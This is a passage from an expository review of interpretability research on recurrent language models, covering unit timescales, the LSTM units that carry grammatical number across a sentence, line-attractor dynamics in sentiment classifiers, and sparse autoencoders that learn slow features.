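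Punctuation may not be the only cue to a sentence boundary. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, removed all punctuation and capital letters from series of 12-word sentences and swapped one word at a time. In the later layers of GPT-2, the effect of a swap on the units still dropped where the next sentence began. Liu and Ding measured predictions rather than units, and a weak boundary signal in the units may have too little effect on the predictions to be detected.

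### Whether higher layers remember longer

Chien and colleagues compared whole layers by correlating each layer's cell states in the original and altered runs. A correlation near 1 means the layer no longer retains the difference between the two beginnings. The correlation rose more slowly in the second layer of the word model than in the first, and most slowly in the third layer of the character model. The GRU and the small LSTM showed the same order. These results and those of Hermans and Schrauwen fairly consistently suggest that higher layers retain information longer.

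Mahto and colleagues found that a higher layer doesn't always have a longer memory. They replaced a word in a test sentence and tracked the change in each layer's cell state as their three-layer LSTMs read on. In the network they trained on WikiText-2, the second layer kept the change longer than the first, as expected. In the network they trained on the Penn Treebank, which had the same design, the first layer kept it longer.

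The corpora differ in subject matter and size, with about 0.9 million training words in the Penn Treebank and 2 million in WikiText-2. Chance differences between training runs could also matter. Training several networks on each corpus would help distinguish these explanations.

A higher layer that responds to old text for longer may not be the layer that stores the information. Suppose the first layer keeps a value for 20 tokens and passes it to the second layer at every token, and the second layer has all its forget gates at 0. The second layer will differ between the two runs for as long as the first one does, without storing anything itself. If it also keeps some of what it receives, its difference will last longer. The second layer can only be faster by this measure, as it was on the Penn Treebank, if it makes little use of the slow units below it.

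Transformers again provide a comparison, because their layers carry no state from token to token. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found that swapping a word in GPT-2's input affected later layers over a much longer stretch of text than early layers, and that an untrained model didn't show this pattern. Training can therefore make higher layers sensitive to more distant words even in a network with no slow storage.

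Mahto and colleagues also trained a version of their LSTM in which they fixed the forget-gate constants beforehand, giving the first layer short timescales and the second a mixture of short and long ones. On both corpora, replacing a word affected the second layer for longer than the first. When they divided the second layer into groups of 100 units by assigned timescale, the effect also faded more slowly in the groups with longer timescales. At least in a network with preset timescales, ranking groups of units by their forget gates gives the same order as ranking them by how long a changed word affects them.

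## Switching units off: how grammatical number is held and released

We can't tell from a unit's timescale what the unit stores or whether the model needs it. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, investigated both questions for the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. Chien and colleagues later measured timescales in the same word-level LSTM, so we know both the function and the timescale of a few of its units.

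In "the boy near the cars greets", the verb agrees with "boy", not the nearer noun "cars", so the model has to carry one bit, singular or plural, across three words. In the number agreement task, the model reads the sentence up to the verb, and the researcher compares the probabilities it gives to "greets" and "greet". The model is correct if it gives the right form the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Lakretz and colleagues generated 600 sentences for each structure and each combination of singular and plural nouns.

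### One unit for singular subjects and one for plural

They set each of the model's 1,300 units to zero at every word, one unit at a time, and ran the task again. Units 988 and 776, both in the second layer, were the only ones whose removal consistently reduced accuracy to about chance when a noun of the other number came before the verb. In the table, a dash marks a drop of less than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact model | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
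|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | 82% | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | 54.0% | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | – | 48.0% |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | – | 63.7% |

Lakretz and colleagues call unit 988 the singular unit and unit 776 the plural unit, because removing either one affects accuracy only when the subject has that number. Neither is necessary when the verb directly follows the subject. In sentences like "the boys near Pat greet", removing the plural unit lowers accuracy from 68.9% to 39.9%, which is worse than guessing. The rest of the network must therefore favour the wrong form, presumably because "Pat" is singular.

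On a collection of natural sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. Lakretz and colleagues would probably have missed the singular unit if they had tested only natural text.

### From the subject to the verb, one word at a time

Lakretz and colleagues worked out how an LSTM unit could store grammatical number reliably, then compared this with the gate values they recorded. The values below are invented, but the first four rows follow the pattern they recorded in the singular unit. The last row shows what their account implies once the verb has arrived.

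| Word read | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| near | 0.98 | 0.3 | −0.90 | −1.20 |
| the | 0.98 | 0 | any value | −1.18 |
| cars | 0.98 | 0 | any value | −1.15 |
| greets | 0.1 | 0 | any value | −0.12 |

At "boy", the unit clears its old contents and writes a negative value, which stands for "singular", then keeps this value across the phrase. At "cars", the input gate is shut, so the plural noun can't change the cell.

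The input gate is still partly open at "near". Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this may help with compound nouns. In "the school buses", for example, the second noun determines the number of the verb, so a unit that shut its gate right after "school" would store the wrong value. A second write through the partly open gate would also explain why the recorded cell states fall below −1. A single write to an empty cell can't bring the state below −1, because neither the input gate nor the candidate can exceed 1 in magnitude.

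The model has to predict the verb from its state after "cars", so the output gate opens at that word. In the example, the singular unit then sends tanh(−1.15), or about −0.82, to the output layer. Its weights to singular verb forms are negative, so its negative output raises their scores. If the weights were −2 for "greets" and +2 for "greet", the unit would add about 1.64 to the score of "greets" and subtract about 1.64 from the score of "greet". This would multiply the odds of "greets" over "greet" by about 26.

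When the subject is plural, the singular unit's input gate stays shut and its cell stays near zero, while the plural unit stores a negative value. This explains why each ablation affects only one kind of subject. Setting the singular unit to zero erases the stored number after a singular subject, but changes little after a plural one because the unit is already near zero.

### What setting a unit to zero can miss

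In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020), Lu, Mardziel and colleagues studied the same network without removing units. They gradually moved the numbers representing the subject from a point midway between "boy" and "boys" to the actual word, and calculated how much of the resulting change in the verb scores passed through each route in the network. Among the 650 units of the second layer, the same two had the most influence.

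But both units were influential whether the subject was singular or plural, which seems to contradict the ablations. The two results are compatible if a unit is at −0.82 after a singular subject and near 0 after a plural one. Its value then distinguishes singular from plural, but setting it to zero disrupts only the singular case. The name "singular unit" therefore fits the effect of ablating the unit, even though the unit carries information about both singular and plural subjects.

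Lu and colleagues also object to calling these units long-range, because they found the units just as influential when the verb immediately follows the subject. I don't think the ablations rule out this short-range influence, since a unit can contribute to a prediction that the model would get right without it.

Lu and colleagues' results also show that the input gate only partly protects the stored number. In sentences like "the boy near the cars greets", the second noun pushed the model towards the wrong verb through these two units more than through most others. When they replaced both layers' candidate values at that noun with averages, accuracy rose from 87% to 93%. Some of the plural in "cars" therefore gets past the gate, and the zeros in the input-gate column above are idealised.

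De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) also point out, in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, that removing units one at a time can't find units that matter only in combination, and that zero may not be a unit's "off" value. They instead trained a procedure to choose a few units and a value for each, so that the model would prefer the other verb form but its other predictions would change as little as possible.

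Changing about three units at every word reversed the model's preference in 99.3% of cases. The procedure chose unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. It also chose two first-layer units, 79 and 498, in every run, although ablating units one at a time had not singled them out. The best values for unit 776 were −1.00 in one direction and +0.52 in the other, so zero was not the most effective setting.

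Changing five units at the subject alone reversed 88.8% of predictions. In the examples De Cao and colleagues plotted, most of these units were almost back to normal at the following words. They suggest that such units only start the memory, and that other units or the cell states hold it. A unit can therefore be essential to a long memory without being slow.

### Ten units that follow the latest noun

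Since the model handles easy sentences without units 988 and 776, it must also store number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from all the other units at the subject, then applied it at later words. The classifier worked fairly well until the second "the" in "the boy near the cars". At "cars", its predictions reversed because the other units now held the number of "cars".

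Ten of these short-range number units were found in the second layer. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random groups of ten units did.

A short-range unit can hold the subject's number across "most probably" just as well as a long-range one can. The next noun then replaces the contents of the short-range unit but mostly does not enter the long-range one. Two units could therefore have the same forget gate values in sentences without an intervening noun and still differ in how long they keep the subject's number when a noun intervenes.

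The model's long-range units almost always hold the right number, even when it chooses the wrong verb. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the short-range units may cause these errors, and their accuracy figures fit this explanation. Adding "kindly" before the verb raises accuracy from 87.2% to 91.2% with a singular subject, and from 92.0% to 99.2% with a plural one. The extra word may give the influence of "cars" time to fade. If the errors arose because the stored number was gradually lost, an extra word should make the task harder.

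### How unit 1150 sets the gates

The long-range units must keep their contents only while a verb is still to come. To find units that could signal this, Lakretz and colleagues used the hidden units to predict how many grammatical phrases were open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", this count rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers", then falls to 2 at "are". They chose test words so that the count didn't simply increase with position in the sentence. A linear formula accounted for 85% of the variance in the count.

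Unit 1150 had one of the largest weights in this formula. Its cell state rises from the subject to the verb and drops sharply afterwards. It stays high when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between, so the unit doesn't simply respond to the first verb.

Unit 1150 has exceptionally strong connections to the gates of both long-range number units. Lakretz and colleagues measured how many standard deviations these connections were from the average connection to the same gates.

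| Connection from unit 1150 | To unit 776 | To unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

For example, suppose that both gates of a number unit would be at 0.5 without unit 1150, and that unit 1150 connects to the forget gate with a weight of +5 and to the input gate with a weight of −5. While unit 1150's output is 0.8, the forget gate is at σ(4), or 0.98, and the input gate is at σ(−4), or 0.02, so the number unit keeps nearly all of its value and takes in almost no new input. If unit 1150's output drops to −0.4, the forget gate falls to 0.12 and the input gate rises to 0.88, and the number unit can store the number of another subject.

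Unit 1150 acts one word late because the gates at each word depend on the other units' outputs after the previous word. If it first becomes positive at "boy", it can't block the write at "boy" and begins to close the input gate only at "near". Its activity is still low at that point, which could be another reason the gate is only partly shut there.

The two number units also suppress each other. Each unit has positive connections to the other's input and forget gates, but its output is negative, so it lowers those gates when it is active.

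The evidence that unit 1150 controls the number units comes from its activity and weights. Lakretz and colleagues did not set the unit to a chosen value and record how the number units' gates responded. They did remove a group of structure-tracking units together, which reduced accuracy in most sentence types with an intervening noun. But removing unit 1150 alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, so other units or the gates' own constants must help keep the number in place.

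### When two subjects wait for their verbs

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) looked for the same mechanism in 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. In 19 of them, the most important number unit had the same pattern of gates as in English. Seven of these used a single unit for both singular and plural, with a positive value for one and a negative value for the other. In every model, removing fewer than four units reduced accuracy to chance on sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun. Grammatical gender depended on a similarly small number of units.

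The gates may encourage this concentration, as Radford and colleagues conjectured for sentiment and Lakretz and colleagues similarly suggest. But gates are not necessary for it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the agreement signal in pythia-1b, a transformer. The attention head retrieves the subject's number when the model is about to predict the verb, so no unit has to hold it across the intervening words. This circuit shrank during training, even though the model had already learned the task within the first 2% of its training steps.

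The Italian recordings also show the number unit releasing its value at the verb. In sentences like "the son says that the boy loves", the unit returns to about zero after "says" and takes a new value at "boy". It can therefore hold the number of each subject in turn, even if one is singular and the other plural.

The unit can't do this when the second subject comes before the first subject's verb. In "the son that the girl near the fathers loves avoids", "girl" comes before "avoids", the verb for "son". The unit keeps the number of "son" until "avoids", across seven words in the Italian version. Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on the inner verb, "loves". The short-range units can't supply the number of "girl" there, because they switch to the number of "fathers".

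The model failed as Lakretz and colleagues had predicted. When the two subjects differed in number, it did worse than guessing on the inner verb, mostly choosing the form that agreed with the outer subject. It did better on the outer verb, although that verb is farther from its subject. Without "near the fathers", the model did better than guessing on the inner verb too, presumably because the short-range units could supply the number. The researchers also tested 61 Italian speakers, who made more errors on inner verbs than on outer ones but still did slightly better than guessing.

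Failure on these sentences is weaker evidence for a shortage of number units than it seems. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested the English LSTM and four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019. All of them did worse than guessing on the inner verb in at least one combination of singular and plural nouns. GPT-2 has no cell that the first subject's number could occupy, so its failure must have another cause. For the LSTMs, recordings of the unit itself are better evidence than failure on these sentences.

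A single unit can also store the grammatical number of more than one noun. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained small LSTMs on an artificial language with many nested pairs of nouns and verbs. In one network, unit 23 carried the numbers of three nouns at once, at different scales. For example, if a unit multiplies its old value by 0.3 at each noun and then adds +1 or −1 for the new noun, after three nouns its cell holds ±1 ± 0.3 ± 0.09, and each of the eight combinations gives a different total.

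When a sentence had two nouns, the unit separated their grammatical numbers well if two other tokens came between successive nouns and verbs, but it no longer held the first noun's number reliably if there were twelve. The networks also did not learn a general rule for nesting. Those that reached sentences nested more deeply than any in training usually got only some of the verbs right, typically the innermost ones. Such networks are therefore limited by the procedure they learn as well as by the number of units they have available. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020), in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, propose that a small number of specialised units also limits human readers, but this remains a hypothesis.

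### Controllers and integrators

Unit 1150 is a fairly slow unit that sets other units' gates. Chien and colleagues asked whether slow units generally do this. For each second-layer unit in the same network, they counted strong connections to the layer's input and forget gates. They called a connection strong if its weight was more than five standard deviations from the average of that unit's outgoing weights. Units with longer processing timescales had more strong connections (r = 0.31), and unit 1150 had the most.

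A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variance, so many slow units have few strong connections. The measure also judges each connection against the same unit's other connections, so a unit with uniformly large weights would have no strong ones. The result therefore means that slow units tend to have more targets to which they connect unusually strongly, not necessarily that they have more influence overall.

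Chien and colleagues then took the 258 largest weights in the layer and looked for the units most densely connected to each other. They found nine, many with medium or long timescales, and called them controllers. They used the name "integrators" for another ten slow units, whose connection patterns were close to the average.

They set each of the two groups to zero to find out what it does, and measured how much probability the model lost on the correct next word. They compared this loss with the loss from removing the same number of random units from the layer. The table gives the difference between the two effects, divided by its spread across 100 batches of text. A negative number means removing the group did more damage than removing random units.

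| Units removed | All words | Last word of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 controllers | −4.85 | +0.67 |
| 10 integrators | +2.50 | −0.34 |

Chien and colleagues summarise this by saying that controllers support prediction overall and integrators support it at the ends of sentences. The claim about controllers holds for text as a whole, but at the last word of a sentence, removing them harmed prediction less than removing random units. The integrators' effect on last words is in the expected direction, since more context has built up by then, but it is small (p = 0.017).

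It is also unclear whether the controllers' effect comes from their slowness or their strong connections. Most units in the layer are fast and have few strong connections, so the random groups differed from the controllers in both respects. Comparing the controllers with equally well-connected fast units would separate the two explanations.

The pattern of connections did not replicate well in the other networks they examined.

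| Network | Correlation between timescale and strong connections | Integrators |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level LSTM, 650 units per layer | 0.31 | found |
| Character-level LSTM | 0.24 | not found |
| Word-level GRU | −0.10 | not found |
| Word-level LSTM, 100 units per layer | −0.05 | similar units found |

In the GRU, even the densely connected core contained fast units as well as slow ones. The GRU and the small LSTM were weaker models, with perplexities of 118 and 99 compared with 52 for the main network, because Chien and colleagues trained them without tuning. Better training might reveal the missing pattern. The evidence linking slowness to control comes mainly from one network, in which unit 1150 is the clearest case.

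### Why the number units measured only three words

Units 988 and 776 can carry number past an intervening noun, yet they had processing timescales of only about 3 words when Chien and colleagues changed the text before ", and". Ranked from slowest to fastest, they were 129th of 635. Unit 1150 had a timescale of about 7 words and ranked 64th.

In the English recordings, a number unit's stored value stays nearly level from the subject to the verb. If the unit lost half of that value every three words, it would have about 40% left after the four words "near the cars kindly" and 20% after seven words. The best Italian unit holds its value across seven words, although nobody has measured that unit's timescale with the context-swap test.

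The most likely explanation is that the number units hold a value only from a subject until its verb. Neither group tested this directly, but it follows from how the gates work. In "The girl kicked the ball, and the boy caught it", the first subject's verb, "kicked", comes before the comma. After that verb, the number of "girl" is no longer needed, and any trace of it disappears when the unit stores the number of "boy".

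In that case, the test measures how soon the next subject arrives. Suppose a number unit keeps a difference perfectly until the new subject and then loses it completely. If the subject is the first word after ", and" in 25% of sentences, the second in 20%, and the third in 20%, the average difference falls to 75%, 55% and then 35% of its initial size. It first drops below half at the third word, so the unit's measured timescale is 3 words. The result would be the same if the unit could hold a value for fifty words, because it depends on where the new subject appears.

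Unit 1150 is harder to explain in this way. It responds to sentence structure, so its values in the two runs may not match until the verb of the new clause, or later if the clause has several parts. This would give it a longer timescale than the number units, but the published results don't show when the values converge.

A representational timescale would also depend on the text. If the text had more long phrases between subjects and verbs, a number unit's average forget gate value would probably be higher, even with the same weights.

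A context swap inside an open dependency would test this explanation. Researchers could give the model "the boy" in one run and "the boys" in the other, then add the same phrase to both before the verb and vary the phrase's length. If the explanation is right, the difference in units 988 and 776 should last until the verb however long the phrase is, at least until the gates start to leak. If the difference instead halves every three words regardless of the verb, the context-swap timescale was accurate.

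## Slow directions spread across many units in review classifiers

Measuring each unit's timescale separately works best if a network stores each piece of information in one unit. But a network can also store a value in a combination of units, and that value can stay constant while every one of those units changes.

Suppose one unit holds 0.3 + n and another holds 0.3 − n, where n alternates between 1 and −1 from token to token. The first unit's values are 1.3, −0.7, 1.3, −0.7, and the second's are −0.7, 1.3, −0.7, 1.3. Both change sign at every token, so by activation persistence both are as fast as a unit can be. But their average is always 0.3. If the rest of the network weights the two units equally, it receives a constant signal that isn't visible in either unit alone.

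Forget gates can be misleading in the same way. Suppose each of two units keeps 0.745 of its own value at every token and also receives 0.245 of the other's value. Based on its own leak alone, each unit has a representational timescale of 3.4 tokens. But at each token the average of the two is multiplied by 0.745 + 0.245 = 0.99, while the difference between them is multiplied by 0.745 − 0.245 = 0.5. The average therefore has a timescale of about 100 tokens, and the difference has a timescale of less than two.

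The context-swap test is less vulnerable to this problem, because n cancels if it is the same in both runs, and any lasting difference in the average shows up in both units. Both units would still count as slow under the test, even though the network stores only one slow quantity.

### Fixed points and modes

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, analysed the whole hidden state at once. They trained their networks to classify reviews as positive or negative, not to predict text. Such a network gives one score after the last word, so it only needs to store what affects that score. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and a fourth design with a single gate, each on Yelp reviews, IMDB reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their main example is an LSTM trained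 on Yelp reviews, with tokens that are roughly words.

The researchers first recorded the classifier's hidden states over 1,000 test reviews and looked for the directions in which the states varied most. A direction is a list of weights, one per unit, and a state's position along it is the weighted sum of the units' values. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance, which had been spread over many more before training.

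The researchers then looked for fixed points, which are states that the network leaves unchanged when it receives no input. They started from states that the network had visited while reading and adjusted each one until a step with zero input barely changed it. They accepted a state if the typical change per unit was below 0.0001. This gave about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a single curve through the space of all units. When they started the network at a random visited state and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

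A curve of fixed points like this is called a line attractor. The state moves towards the curve from either side and can then stay at any point along it. Its position on the curve can therefore store a number, such as how positive the review has been so far. The curve ran in nearly the same direction as the output weights, so moving along it changed the network's score.

To find out how long the state keeps its position, Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated the network as linear near each fixed point:

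$$\Delta h_t \approx J\,\Delta h_{t-1} + B\,x_t$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the state's displacement from the fixed point and $x_t$ represents the current word. Each entry of the matrix $J$ is the rate at which one unit's next value changes with another unit's present value, and the entries of $B$ are the corresponding rates for the input.

For most displacements, $J$ changes both the size and the direction. But in certain directions it only multiplies the displacement by a number $\lambda$, called an eigenvalue. Each such direction, with its eigenvalue, is a mode. In the example of two connected units, the average and the difference are the modes, with eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.5. After $k$ tokens a displacement along a mode has been multiplied by $\lambda^k$, so its time constant $\tau$ follows the formula for the representational timescale, with the eigenvalue in place of the forget gate:

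$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\log|\lambda|}\right|$$

| Eigenvalue | Time constant | Share left after 175 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 1,000 tokens | 84% |
| 0.99 | about 100 tokens | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 tokens | practically none |

Unlike a forget gate, an eigenvalue includes the effect of connections between units. An eigenvalue above 1 also gives a positive time constant, but the displacement grows by a factor of e in that time instead of shrinking.

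In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode lasted about 1,000 tokens, the next two lasted about 100, and the others faded faster. Since the average Yelp review has about 175 words, only a few modes can carry information from the beginning of a typical review to the end.

### What happens to "great"

In the linear approximation, each word adds its own contribution to the state, and the contributions don't interact. After $k$ further tokens, what remains of a word's contribution is

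$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,(\ell_a\cdot B x)$$

The product $\ell_a\cdot Bx$ measures how much of the word's input enters mode $a$. The factor $\lambda_a^k$ is the share that remains after $k$ steps, and $r_a$ is the direction in which it appears in the state. The vectors $\ell_a$ and $r_a$ can differ, so a word may enter a mode through some units and affect different units later.

Suppose that "great" moves the state by 0.50 along the slowest mode, with an eigenvalue of 0.999, and by 0.80 along a fast mode, with an eigenvalue of 0.5. Ten tokens later, the slow part is still 0.495, and the fast part has shrunk to less than 0.001. The state has settled at a new point on the line, a little further towards "positive". A neutral word such as "the" might move the state by 0.01 along the slow mode and by 0.30 along the fast one, so ten tokens later the state is almost back where it was.

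These numbers are invented, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured the same pattern. They used the weights of a separate classifier to choose 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, then compared their effects. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along the slowest mode, and neutral words had little effect on it. This held at fixed points all along the line.

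The network therefore mostly adds up positive and negative words. A bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight and ignores word order, does the same thing without a recurrent state, so its accuracy is a useful comparison.

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Simple recurrent network | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
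| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

The gated networks have a clear advantage only on Yelp, where it is about two points. On IMDB, the bag of words beats all of the networks. A slow running total explains most of these classifiers' performance, but the task requires little else.

The time constants are rough estimates. The linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10%, and the errors accumulated over a review. It classified whole reviews much worse than the LSTM did. The slowest mode's time constant is very sensitive to small errors, because an eigenvalue of 0.998 instead of 0.999 would halve it to 500 tokens.

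The analysis also assumes zero input, but real words change the gates. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated it with the average of all word vectors as the input and got the same results. But that average was within 0.008 of zero, so the results were unlikely to differ much. The 1,000-token figure is best read as "longer than a typical review".

### When the slow states don't form a line

The line appeared in nearly every combination of network and dataset that Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried. One exception, a simple recurrent network trained on Yelp, had an unstable oscillation.

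Later work suggests that the shape depends on the task. Sorting reviews into two classes requires one running number, the balance of evidence between them. Researchers had found that classifiers with N classes use N − 1 dimensions. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, tested this on requests to a voice assistant, such as adding a song to a playlist. Their dataset has seven kinds of request, so they expected six dimensions. In networks with 20 hidden units, four dimensions were enough to capture 95% of the variance in a GRU and a simple recurrent network, and five in an LSTM.

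These classifiers also had no single line or sheet of resting states. Their states moved outwards into separate clusters, one for each kind of request. The fixed points included attractors, which draw in nearby states from every direction, and saddle points, which draw states in along some directions and push them away along others. The number of each depended on the network's type and size.

A network may not need a slow mode even to add up evidence. In one standard task, a network receives two streams of numbers and a cue that indicates which one to add up. Networks trained on this task usually develop a line attractor for each cue. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes an alternative solution in which the activity did not follow slow points and the modes near the fixed points were not close to stable. Researchers therefore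 still have to check each network for a line attractor.

### How "not" changes the next few words

A running total can't handle "not good", because it would count "good" as praise. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied a GRU trained on Yelp reviews to find what the first analysis had missed. Shuffling the words of each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about four points, so it was using word order.

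They first trained networks on an artificial language in which some words have a value from −2 to +2. One modifier, like "extremely", doubles the value of the next word, and another, like "not", reverses the values of the next four. The networks learned to keep the total on a line attractor. The modifiers pushed the state off the line instead of along it, and it stayed off for one token after "extremely" and four after "not".

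The GRU trained on real reviews behaved similarly. To find the words responsible, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to the words that followed. The largest changes came from words like "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", though "two" and "poisoning" also passed their threshold.

Away from the line, the network responds differently to the same word. A simplified version of their model for the effect of a word on the score is

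$$\text{effect} = \beta + m\,\beta_{\text{mod}}$$

where $\beta$ is the word's normal effect, $m$ is the state's distance from the line in a particular direction, and $\beta_{\text{mod}}$ is how much the word's effect changes with that distance. Suppose that "good" has $\beta = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{mod}} = -2$, and that "not" sets $m$ to 1. If "good" comes next, its effect is 1 − 2 = −1, so the network counts it as criticism. Meanwhile $m$ shrinks as the state returns to the line. With a time constant of 4.3 tokens, the effect of "good" changes as follows:

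| Neutral words between "not" and "good" | Value of m | Effect of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.79 | −0.59 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | +0.80 |

"Not" changes how the next few words affect the running total, and doesn't have to change the total itself. Its own trace then disappears, but its effect on those words stays in the slow direction.

In the real GRU, two directions captured 96.2% of the variance in these displacements. Negations lay on one side of the plane formed by these directions, and intensifiers such as "extremely" lay on the other. The average time constants in the two directions were 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, and after "not" or "extremely" the state returned close to the line within 5 to 10 tokens. The paper also says that the effects last "tens of tokens", but this is inconsistent with a time constant of 4.3 tokens, which leaves only 1% of the displacement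 after 20 tokens.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then ablated the modifier directions by removing the part of the state that lay in them at every token. Accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words, whereas removing three random directions had almost no effect. They also added short-lived modifiers to a bag-of-words classifier, which raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63% and closed about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%.

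The fast directions therefore provide most of the GRU's advantage over counting words, although they account for little of the variance and hardly appear in the two directions with the most.

Fast modes also give extra weight to the beginning and end of a review. The GRU starts each review away from the line, on the same side as the intensifiers, so it exaggerates the first words. Words like "awful" have an extra effect on the score that normally fades with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens, so some of it remains if the review ends soon after them. Both effects improve accuracy only slightly. Removing the displacement at the start reduced the number of correct answers on the test set by 68, or 0.17 percentage points, and adding 50 blank tokens at the end reduced it by 20, or 0.05 points.

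An LSTM handled "not" and "extremely" much as the GRU did. The simple recurrent network did not learn to do this. In theory it could use the same mechanism, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that it was too hard to train.

### Why single units can still matter

Single units can have large effects in language models, although these results seem to favour directions over units. Fixing the sentiment unit changes the opinion in generated reviews, and setting either of two number units to zero reduces verb agreement accuracy to chance in some sentences. If a network spread grammatical number evenly over 100 units, removing one would take away only about 1% of the signal, so it would probably change very little.

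Ablation alone doesn't prove that a unit stores a value by itself. In the first example, setting the unit that holds 0.3 + n to zero makes the average of the pair jump between −0.35 and 0.65. This shows that the unit is essential, but the pair stored 0.3 jointly. The evidence that the number units store values individually is stronger because their own cell states stay nearly level from the subject to the verb, and their gates open and close at the right words.

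The evidence that the classifiers spread their slow direction over many units is also indirect. Maheswaranathan and colleagues show that most traces look hard to interpret and that the slow states form a line, but they don't report how many units contribute to it. One way to count them is to scale the direction $r$ to length 1 and compute $1/\sum_i r_i^4$. This gives 1 if the direction involves only one unit and N if it mixes N units equally.

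In the LSTM equations, if the forget gates are steady and little information returns through other units, each cell is a mode of its own, with its forget gate as the eigenvalue. A slow direction should then involve about one unit, provided that the gates differ. If two cells both have gates at 0.99, any mixture of them also decays by a factor of 0.99, so the slow direction could be either cell or a mixture. When a loop through several units maintains the value, we expect the slow direction to include all of them.

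The task may also affect how many units contribute to the slow direction. A language model has to hold the number of a subject until the verb and then release it while keeping other information, which is easiest if one gate controls the value. A review classifier never has to release its total before the end of the review, so it gains less from a separate gate for the total. This hypothesis could explain why language models store number in one or two units while classifiers may spread their total across more. Training the same LSTM architecture on reviews, once as a language model and once as a classifier, and counting the units that contribute to the slow direction in each would test it directly.

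Units also remain useful in research on transformers. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists single neurons that respond to the words "hot" and "slow".

### Learning slow and fast directions

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to look for directions in current language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each of the model's internal states as a sum of a few of them. The standard version treats every token separately, so nothing in its training favours features that stay active across many tokens. Three recent methods change this, and their main experiments all used transformers.

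In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserved 20% of a sparse autoencoder's features and trained them to have similar values at neighbouring tokens. They tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The reserved features grouped exam questions by subject and the others grouped words by part of speech, although the autoencoder was given neither kind of label.

It is less certain that the reserved features are slower. Bhalla and colleagues measured how abruptly features change relative to the change in the model's state, so lower numbers mean steadier features. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same kind of autoencoder on the same two models and used the same measure.

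| Model and study | Reserved features | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M, Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The results agree for Gemma, but the order is reversed for Pythia. Luo and colleagues also found no clear difference between the two groups in how long a feature's signal lasted after it became active.

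Their own method doesn't assign speeds in advance. Each feature has a stored value $h$ that mixes its previous value with its new activation $a$:

$$h_t = \lambda\,h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,a_t$$

Training sets a separate $\lambda$ for each feature, up to 0.999. $\lambda$ tends to rise if an old activation helps reconstruct later states of the model. Most of the 16,384 features ended up fast, with a small tail of slow ones, much like the timescales of LSTM units. Fast features were active more often at nouns, and slow ones more often at punctuation and conjunctions. The slowest features indicated the subject of a passage nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels.

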